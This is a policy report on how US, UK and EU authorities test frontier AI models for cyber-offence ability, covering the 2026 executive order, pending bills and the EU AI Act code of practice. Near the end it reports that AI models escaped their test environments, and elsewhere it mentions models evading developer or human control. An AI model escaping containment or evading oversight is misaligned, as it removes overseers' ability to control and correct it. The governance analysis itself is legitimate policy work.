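CAISI's leadership was also unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July, reported that observers attributed the decision partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. By November the head of CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, was filling in as director.

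The US produces most of the leading models but spends far less than Britain on testing them. The US government gives CAISI $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. In July, Transformer estimated a smaller gap, with UK AISI receiving almost six times as much money as CAISI and employing more than three times as many people.

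The Associated Press also reported, citing two anonymous former government officials, that the administration had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI. Critics feared that political staff might change or tone down findings to suit the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argued that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that called for executive discretion and secrecy. In his view, this pushed aside other risks, such as those to privacy and civil rights.

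Others told the news agency that working closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Recent events offer some support for this. According to Transformer, CAISI had only a marginal role when the administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Its staff had apparently tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, but the results seem to have had little influence. An expert unit is more likely to be heard if it reports to the people making such decisions.

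But influence inside government does not protect CAISI's findings from interference. When CAISI published its assessments, outsiders could compare officials' claims with its numbers. If it reports only to the White House, outsiders would be unable to tell whether someone had softened a result. The Associated Press described no case of this happening. The arrangement would be easier to defend if CAISI resumed publishing, because it could then advise the president while keeping an independent public record.

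System cards also offer some evidence of how useful each institute's tests are to developers. Transformer noted that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. Differences in funding and staffing may explain part of this gap. CAISI may also have given developers findings that they could not publish, so the lack of public credit does not prove that its testing was worse.

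### The legal position in Britain

UK AISI has no legal power over developers, despite its larger budget and fuller reports. British law does not require a company to give the institute a model before release or to report the results of its own hacking tests. In July 2024, the Labour government promised to seek legislation placing requirements on developers of the most powerful models. About 20 months later, it had produced neither a bill nor a consultation, according to *The upcoming King's Speech* (2026), an opinion article in Computer Weekly.

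The government had still not introduced a bill by September 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. That month Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. It appears to be the only new bill since then aimed at the most powerful models. It is a private member's bill, introduced by an individual MP rather than the government, and such bills rarely become law. Its second reading, the first main debate on a bill, was due on 13 November, but Mondaq thought it unlikely to go much further without government support.

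Sobel's bill would ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines by a system's capacity to seriously damage national security by overcoming or evading human authorities. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill would also set up a framework to monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that could contribute to such a system. Monitoring precursors might give officials information about models in development, but a duty to report hacking test results would provide those results much more directly.

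Ministers have considered narrower measures. In October AI minister Kanishka Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", and the government said it was looking at how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents. It linked this work to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before the House of Lords. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. She told ITPro that even incident reporting might apply only to operators of essential services that are attacked, not to the companies whose models carried out the attack.

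On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for international agreement that developers should tell governments and the public about risks and that independent experts should check their work. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI and promised to put the subject at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he also asked developers to be transparent and work with UK AISI on new standards.

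## The US executive order of June 2026 and its classified benchmark

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, more than sixteen months after he rescinded President Biden's reporting rule. The new order directs government agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking ability and to design a way for developers to submit unreleased models voluntarily. It gives the deciding role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The order does not require companies to report anything, and it does not mention CAISI.

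Much of the order deals with defending American computer systems. For example, it creates a clearinghouse where agencies and companies can coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute patches. The provisions on new models are in section 3.

### The benchmark and the threshold

Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave three departments 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities. The departments were the Treasury, Defense (through the NSA's director) and Homeland Security (through CISA, the agency that defends civilian government networks). They had to consult White House officials and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body.

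The departments also had to settle the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The government seeks early access only to models above it. The Director of the NSA makes the determination and must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant, the director of CISA and, as appropriate, other Defense Department officials, but need not follow their advice. The order does not require the Director to consult NIST, so the government's main civilian experts on testing AI help design the process but have no guaranteed say in the decision.

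It is not entirely clear what the Director decides, because "such a determination" could mean setting the threshold, deciding that a particular model exceeds it, or both. Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), takes it to mean both.

Companies could work out for themselves whether a model met the computing-power threshold in Biden's order. Under the 2026 order, a company cannot be sure whether its model qualifies until the government runs a secret test and compares the result with a secret threshold. Unlike computing power, the test measures hacking ability directly, but the government can run it only if the developer submits the model.

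### What a developer may do

The order provides for a framework under which developers may ask the government to determine whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer may also work with officials to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Government access is subject to protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, and to safeguards against insiders who might leak or steal the model.

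The order counts the 30 days back from release to the trusted partners, as the Congressional Research Service explained in July. Press accounts often mistakenly count them back from public release, including JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* and Forlini's (2026) *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

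If a developer plans to give a model to selected banks and utilities on 1 March and to the public on 1 May, government access under the order could start on 30 January. If the window ended at public release instead, it would open about two months later, on 1 April, when the partners had already been using the model for a month.

Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that gave the NSA two days would still comply with the order. The order doesn't limit how long a developer's own staff may use a model before the government sees it. It also doesn't specify how the window works for a developer that skips the partner stage and releases a model directly to the public, for example by posting its weights online.

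The final clause of section 3 says that the section must not be read as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order therefore creates a voluntary government test, and developers do not need the result before releasing a model. However, the clause limits only section 3, and the order leaves agencies' other legal powers intact. Later in June, the administration used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its newest models.

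### What the order leaves open

The term "covered frontier model" has no public definition. Breaking Defense (2026) noted on the day of signing that the order did not explain how the NSA would define it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the definition would cover one model a year or every major release.

The order also does not require the testers to write a report, and it does not specify what results a report must contain or which official must receive it. Agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a company could submit a model and never learn how it scored. The order contains no procedure for appealing a designation and expressly creates no enforceable rights.

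The order sets no criteria for who can be a trusted partner. Elsewhere it mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that agencies could help to get covered models, but it doesn't limit trusted partners to such organisations. The choice of partners has commercial consequences, because a security company with early access to the strongest model has an advantage over its rivals.

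Designation as a covered model has no stated consequence beyond the request for access. The order does not require the developer to add safeguards or delay release, however well the model performs. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the order relies on existing funds and does not make clear what resources the agencies would have for the technical work.

### The framework of August 2026

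On 3 August a White House official said that the framework had been complete by the 1 August deadline. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. The White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using it. Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026) reported that the official also gave no immediate details of the metrics or how the government would report results.

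White House staff went through the framework with companies the next day. Forlini's sources said that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and some smaller companies attended. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that day that the administration did not plan to publish the framework (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, and it doesn't require the framework to be published. The White House official told Axios that being unclassified did not mean officials would "broadcast them to everyone".

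The framework may have changed little for the largest developers. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that people expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way. The government had worked closely with OpenAI before the July debut of GPT-5.6, and Google said the same month that it had given officials its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

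Officials have disclosed little since. In late August the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The order provides for access only to covered models, which sounds much narrower, but the agency cannot tell which models are above the threshold without testing some that turn out to be below it.

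AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* gives the fullest list of participants: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. The government does not appear to have confirmed that list or named any model that the NSA's director has designated. CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. On 13 October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed unknowns including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would affect UK AISI's early access to American models.

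### The NSA as author and judge of the standard

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects that one official both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Liu argues that no one outside the process has the expertise and access to catch a mistake. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, also stresses that an intelligence agency, not a civilian body such as NIST, makes the final decision.

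Mistakes in classifying models are likely enough to matter. If the test allows only a few attempts, a model near the threshold could fall on either side by chance. If the NSA sets the threshold too high, a dangerous model could reach partners without government review. A threshold that is too low would lead the agency to spend its limited time on models that pose little risk.

There is still a reasonable case for giving the NSA this role. Its staff know how real intrusions work, and they can test models against techniques too sensitive to show a civilian agency or a private firm. The consultation requirement also brings in other officials, although all of them serve the same administration. But the national security agencies are also customers for these models, which gives the NSA a reason to stay on good terms with the companies whose models it judges. According to the Congressional Research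 Service, a presidential memorandum of 5 June directs the agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff.

Liu proposes adding outside assessors. The Defense Department would appoint some of its federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Their long-term government contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu concedes that another assessor would add time and cost, but argues that the centres already have the contracts, secure facilities and technical staff.

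The proposal would make the process more independent of developers than of the government, because the Defense Department pays for these centres and the NSA is part of that department. The centres could probably catch a badly designed task or a miscounted score, but they would be less able to resist pressure from the department for a particular result. A second assessment would also have to fit into a window of at most 30 days. Liu's other, simpler proposal is for NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions they perform. A hospital network or software company could then judge whether it qualified, and the criteria would reveal nothing about the benchmark.

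### Developers that decline

The Congressional Research Service warned that the voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers refused to take part, if the criteria for covered models were too narrow or if the review was too short to find the risks. Developers might refuse because taking part could expose them to probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and red-team results, and because the agencies' store of sensitive information could attract hackers.

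Several critics think refusal is hardly a real option. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in late June that the order had established an involuntary approval system, citing the withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable model and the restriction of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to a small set of companies. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) called the framework "voluntary" in name only. OpenAI accepted the restriction on GPT-5.6 but objected to making such government control of access a long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

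These episodes are good evidence of government pressure, but both took place before the framework was complete, so they are weaker evidence about the framework itself. The administration had other tools, including export controls. A formal permit system would be harder to defend in court. An analysis in Just Security argued that the president could not legally create one without a new law or an existing statutory power, and that the order invokes no such power.

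Informal pressure can fill part of the gap that the Research Service identified, since a large American developer has much to lose from a dispute with Washington. Such pressure works less well on a foreign developer such as Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 finished one of UK AISI's cyber ranges. Smaller American companies may also be left out because, as Semafor observed, companies that had not been briefed would have to decide whether to opt in to a process they had not seen.

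### Secrecy and its costs

The case for secrecy is strongest for the benchmark itself. Publishing it would make its tasks unreliable for later tests and could show attackers which techniques the models can carry out. Publishing the exact threshold might also encourage a developer to keep a model's measured score just below it.

Those arguments do not cover everything the White House has withheld. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts that some details could help attackers, but argues that there is no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for evaluating one. Without them, the public cannot tell whether a decision to pass a model or hold it back was based on the model's merits or on its developer's relationship with the administration.

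Secrecy also favors large companies that have read the rules, because they can plan their testing and launch dates around them while small competitors have to guess. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the preview largely left out open-source developers. Nvidia and Meta, which both release open models, attended the August meeting, where Axios reported that open-source models came up, but people who build and adapt such models outside large companies had no comparable opportunity.

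In early August a group of senators asked the administration to work with Congress on a clear public framework, according to the Office of Senator Warner (2026). IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reported in September that more than two dozen advocates on the left and right had asked for the review process to be made public. The administration refused in November to release key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, which suggests that these appeals had little effect.

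The government has since shown that it can inform the public about cyber capabilities without revealing methods. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said that American developers had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026), the agencies assessed the findings with the companies and saw no immediate and widespread threat. The agencies did not identify the affected systems. The article does not link the disclosures to the August framework, but officials could summarise benchmark results in the same way, stating that they had tested a model, whether it was above the threshold and whether its developer had acted on their advice.

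### Proposals to make testing mandatory

An executive order can be revoked as quickly as Biden's was. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* therefore argues that Congress should legislate, since a statute would also bind the next administration. Congress had passed no AI law by mid-October.

The government could impose some requirements without a new law. In May, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) proposed that companies should have to complete a pre-deployment evaluation and get approval for release before they could win federal contracts. The advocacy group also wanted the government to require reports on cyber and other national defence risks under the Defense Production Act, the legal basis of Biden's reporting rule. The reporting requirement could also reach companies that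 did not want federal contracts.

The same group joined a coalition that wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September. The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), called for binding government safety standards and mandatory, independent audits. Its signatories argued that voluntary transparency reveals only what the companies allow. They also asked Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

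Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, focused on the government's capacity to test. In a letter of 13 October, described in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, they asked the administration to give CAISI enough money and expertise to keep up with frontier models. They also asked for independent testing capacity at CAISI, the Energy Department and the national laboratories, supplemented by qualified private testers. These requests would address CAISI's small budget, but they would not by themselves oblige a developer to hand over a model. In a second letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) released on 17 November, the senators focused on defence. They called for standards for AI tools that find and fix flaws, and for CISA to help spread those tools to organisations such as banks,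 hospitals and utilities.

Cantwell's own plan, outlined in MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, goes further. NIST would write standards for systems capable of catastrophic harm, including through cyberattacks. Government and independent experts would test models continuously, and auditors would check before release that developers had met the federal safeguards. Developers would have to give testers the access they need and report incidents involving dangerous cyber capabilities.

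The libertarian Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* welcomed the reliance on NIST because its standards are usually voluntary. NIST develops them with industry and revises them often, which makes them easier to adapt than prescriptive rules. This is an advantage because a benchmark in this field can become too easy within months. But Congress could let NIST keep revising the tests and still require companies to disclose the results.

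The bill closest to the executive order is the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced on 10 November. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains how it would work. A developer would have to give the NSA access to a covered model, and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, before first releasing it or deploying it after substantial changes. The NSA would have 30 days to look for serious cyber, chemical, biological or radiological dangers, and could extend the review by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying the model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead.

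The bill would turn the voluntary test into a duty to report and, in most cases, to get permission before release. The deadline protects companies from an endless review, but an understaffed NSA could run out of time and let a dangerous model through. The NSA would remain the judge, so Liu's objection would apply with greater force, because the agency's decision could block a release. Gottheimer responds that private testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

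Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had already proposed compulsory testing by a different agency, the Energy Department. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would create a programme there for developers whose systems cross a threshold of computing power, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers could not deploy a model without complying, and violators would face steep daily fines. The bill would move the decision away from the intelligence agencies, but its computing threshold would have the same weakness as Biden's trigger.

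Some developers also want federal law. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules. Anthropic has offered lawmakers a draft bill, described in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The bill would require developers to test frontier models, disclose their findings and undergo periodic evaluation by independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the outcome. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

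The government could then ask a federal judge to halt the model, but only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Cyber test results alone would rarely be enough to prove such a risk. The draft would also override certain state laws and bar every other federal agency from suspending a model, which would help a company that had just been through a suspension. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill.

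The most restrictive proposal comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, whose bills would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026), the House version would stop the training of systems above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in Biden's order, until the department had enough staff and had issued its safety rules. Unreleased systems could not be deployed in the meantime, so the question of what to report before a release would rarely arise.

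The administration has moved towards some requirements without accepting mandatory review of models. In late September it secured a voluntary safety accord from the leading companies, and on 4 October Trump created a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Clayton said the group was considering mandatory reporting of incidents. Unlike test results, which can warn the government before outsiders get access to a model, incident reports cover only what a model has already done.

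His deputy on the task force, Scott Kupor, spoke more directly about pre-release testing. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he said that developers must test their products before release and that the government would not simply wait for companies to report that they had done so. He suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the power to verify compliance. Kupor opposed a broad slowdown, arguing that rival countries would continue to advance. The task force has 120 days to make its recommendations, so they are due at the start of February 2027.

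## The EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models

The European Union already has the kind of binding law that several American bills would create. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them and reduce the dangers they pose. The Act applies to foreign companies that offer models in the EU, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine companies that break it. The Act states these duties only in general terms, and a voluntary code of practice supplies the detail. Under the code, a developer sends the Commission's AI Office a confidential report on each new model, including the results of its hacking tests.

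### Which models carry systemic risk

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The law firm Steptoe describes two ways for a model to enter this category. It qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

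Designation could in principle cover a model that was dangerous at hacking but took little computing power to train, which Biden's interim rule would not have covered. But someone would first have to notice the danger, and these provisions don't require developers to look for it in models that fall outside the category.

A fixed threshold can also catch too many models, because more developers can afford a given amount of computing power each year. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would face the systemic-risk duties. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they warned that the threshold, which covered a handful of models when the Act passed, might soon stop serving its purpose.

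Open-source models are not exempt from these duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must also notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk while still developing it. The AI Office should therefore know about the model well before receiving any test results.

Article 55 of the Act contains the main duties. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers must evaluate their models to find and reduce systemic risks, assess and mitigate those risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and attack. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* confirms that these duties have applied since 2 August 2025. For the first year, however, the Commission could not enforce them.

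The code appeared on 10 July 2025, three weeks before the duties took effect. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of complying with Article 55 into ten commitments. According to *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission), the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Following it is not conclusive proof of compliance, so the AI Office could still find that a signatory had broken the law.

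### What the code asks on cyber offence

Unlike the Seoul commitments, the code specifies cyber offence as a risk that every signatory must assess. The other three specified risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, loss of human control over a model, and harmful manipulation.

The code defines the risk as enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including attacks on critical infrastructure. A model may do this by giving less skilled people abilities they lacked, or by letting attackers, including expert groups, cause much more damage, for example by finding flaws and writing exploits automatically.

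For each risk, the developer writes scenarios of how harm could occur, tests the model, and estimates the harm's probability and severity. The estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate", which two developers could use for very different levels of danger.

The code asks for evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art", and its examples include question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming, simulations and uplift studies. It doesn't name a particular benchmark or set a pass mark for hacking tests. It is more specific about test conditions and covers most of the choices that can change a score. Test teams should have access, as appropriate, to the model version with the fewest safeguards, and enough computing power for long runs and repeated attempts. They also need time to prepare and analyse the tests, and the code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods.

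Testers must also work at least as hard to bring out the model's abilities as the attackers in the developer's scenarios would. This rule is sensible, but because the developer writes the scenarios, it also influences how thorough the test must be. Testers need good tools and a large token budget if the imagined attacker is a well-funded criminal group, but a much smaller test is enough if the attacker is an amateur.

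The code lists "large enough sample sizes" among the signs of a sound test but does not give a number. A developer could argue that ten attempts on a cyber range are enough, even though the result would be imprecise.

### Outside evaluators

Signatories must also have independent external evaluators test the model. An evaluator qualifies only if it has expertise in the risk, adequate information security, and no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. The code doesn't specify whether a testing firm that earns much of its income from one developer is financially dependent on it. This gap matters for cyber offence because few organisations have the skills and cyber ranges needed for testing.

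Under one of two exemptions, a developer may go without an external evaluator if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found no one qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The other exemption is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already gone through the process or was on the market before the code appeared. The new model must score no higher than the older one on suitable lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm and know of no change that would materially increase the risk.

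A new model with much better hacking skills should fail this test, but the improvement might not show up in scores on a benchmark that has become too easy, as Cybench has. The exemption is safe only if developers use harder benchmarks or take the other two conditions seriously.

### Who decides that a risk is acceptable

The developer decides in advance how much risk it will accept. For cyber offence, it must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and describe the safeguards each tier would require. It then compares its model with the tiers, leaving a safety margin for weak tests, later improvements and safeguards that attackers might get around.

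If the risk is unacceptable, or looks likely to become so soon, the developer must fix the problem before going ahead. That can mean adding safeguards, limiting access, or keeping the model off the market. The AI Office doesn't set the tiers or approve them beforehand, so a developer with a lenient cyber tier could follow the code's procedure exactly and release a model that a stricter competitor would hold back.

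The code limits this freedom by requiring the developer to justify its tiers in a safety framework, which the AI Office can read without redactions. The framework must also state when the developer expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. This forecast could give officials months of warning about a jump in hacking ability, whereas test results are available only once the model exists.

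### The Model Report

The AI Office gets its information about a particular model from the Safety and Security Model Report. It must contain:

- a description of the model and its versions, how the developer expects people to use it, and how it is meant to behave
- a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable, the conditions under which that argument would fail, and how the developer decided to proceed
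- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, with the tasks, the scoring, the methods for bringing out the model's abilities, and comparisons with human performance where they exist
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully brought out
- the safeguards, their limitations, and the measures that protect the model from theft
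- any available reports from external evaluators, or a justification for not using one
- an outline of how the developer intends to improve the model over the next six months, and any technical advances that change the wider risk

The random samples are especially useful for hacking tests, since they can show an official whether the model lacked the skill, refused the task, or failed because the test software broke. The AI Office can ask for more samples if five are too few. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail.

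Samwald and colleagues set the following deadlines.

| Document | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Safety framework, final version | Four weeks after the developer notifies the Commission of the model, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market |
| Safety framework, access for the AI Office | Five business days after the developer confirms the framework |
| Model Report | By the time the model goes on the market |
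| Model Report, if the developer delays it | Up to 15 business days later, with an interim report in the meantime |
| Updated Model Report | Five business days after the developer confirms the update |
| First report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure | Two days after the developer learns of its model's involvement |
| First report of a serious cybersecurity breach | Five days after the developer learns of its model's involvement |
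| Public summary | No date |

Under the code, a developer can submit its Model Report on the day it launches the model, so the AI Office may have no chance to read the report, let alone repeat a test, before customers start using the model. The American executive order, though voluntary, at least provides for government access before a model reaches trusted partners.

The permitted delay makes the gap longer. A developer may use the delay only if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith. The interim report must contain the argument for going ahead and any changes in the wider risk, but it need not contain the evaluation results. If a developer launched a model on Monday 5 October 2026 and used the full delay, the AI Office might not receive the hacking scores until 26 October.

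Under the Act, a model goes on the market when the provider first supplies it in the EU for commercial distribution or use, even free of charge. A limited release to European partners would therefore probably count, while use by the developer's own staff would not make the report due. The code covers internal use in other ways. Signatories must run lighter tests at chosen points during development, and must stop developing or using a model if they find its risks unacceptable. The eventual report must also describe how the model has been used, including any work on developing other models, though the AI Office might not learn about that work until months later.

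A developer must update its report if a change, such as extra training, new tools or more computing power per task, materially weakens the case that the risks are acceptable. If the developer itself makes the change, it must finish the update before offering the changed model. It must also send an update on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one is due within a month, or the model counts as similarly safe.

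The AI Office normally receives the full report, but a signatory may redact material if national security law requires it. Results from the NSA's classified benchmark could fall under this exception. An American developer might then know that its model had crossed the NSA's threshold but be unable to tell the AI Office. It would still have to report its own tests.

### Confidentiality and the public summary

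The Model Report is not public. Signatories must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove commercial secrets and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The summary need only describe the results and safeguards at a high level. Signatories don't have to publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe. In California, by contrast, a frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a model.

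There are good reasons to keep much of the full report confidential. Its random samples, like any full account of a hacking test, might help attackers. Details of how the company protects its model could help someone steal it, and competitors would want to see the six-month plans. A company may also be more open about a failed safeguard if only a regulator will read about it. The Act's confidentiality rules cover information that developers send to the AI Office.

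These reasons don't justify withholding everything. Without the report, outsiders cannot check the argument that a model's hacking ability is acceptable, compare one company's cyber tiers with another's, or find out whether the AI Office challenged a weak test. They may not know whether the report arrived on time. A summary could safely include the basic test conditions and the filing date, but the code doesn't require this.

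Independent researchers could provide public evidence about hacking ability that doesn't depend on the developer's own account. After release, signatories must give an adequate number of external evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Similarly safe models are again exempt. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. However, the developer writes the criteria for selecting evaluators, and the code doesn't define an adequate number.

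### Who signed

In September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has made the same commitments on cyber offence and Model Reports as the others but must show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot were not on the list.

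The number of signatories is a poor guide to how many companies file Model Reports, because a company can sign the safety chapter without making, or planning to make, a model with systemic risk. Several of the 21 signatories are small or specialised firms. For hacking tests, it matters much more that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed than how many companies signed in total.

Companies that don't sign the code must still comply with Article 55 and show by other adequate means that they do. The Commission says signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty. The code's tiers, deadlines and random samples don't automatically apply to non-signatories, so the AI Office may need to ask them for their cyber results, which it can do only if it knows the model exists.

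### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can now request technical documents, evaluate models itself, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In extreme cases, the Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn or recalled. It does not approve models before release, so these powers are mainly useful once a model is on sale.

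The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The grounds listed in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* include breaking the Act, ignoring a request for information, giving misleading answers and refusing access to a model for an evaluation. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently. Failing to send a Model Report is not a separate ground, because the report comes from the voluntary code. To fine a developer that sent no report, the Commission would have to show that the developer had also broken the Act, or formally request the information and penalise a refusal.

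The AI Office has scientific help from a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Whistleblowers also have a confidential tool, which they could use to alert officials to a hacking test that a developer had left out of its report.

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* as 29 August. One group of requests concerned safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly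 confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. Another group went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, wrote that the AI Office had been very cooperative until August and now expected companies to have their documents ready. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. It is unclear from the published accounts whether officials asked for the results of particular hacking tests, though they asked similar questions about external evaluations.

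The requests followed a summer in which AI models escaped from their test environments. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), relaying a report by the German news site Heise, linked the two and quoted a Commission spokesman as saying it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control. The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine models itself, which would make it less dependent on developers' own reports, and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have announced a fine or a formal evaluation of a model under these powers.

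### The EU's access to Mythos

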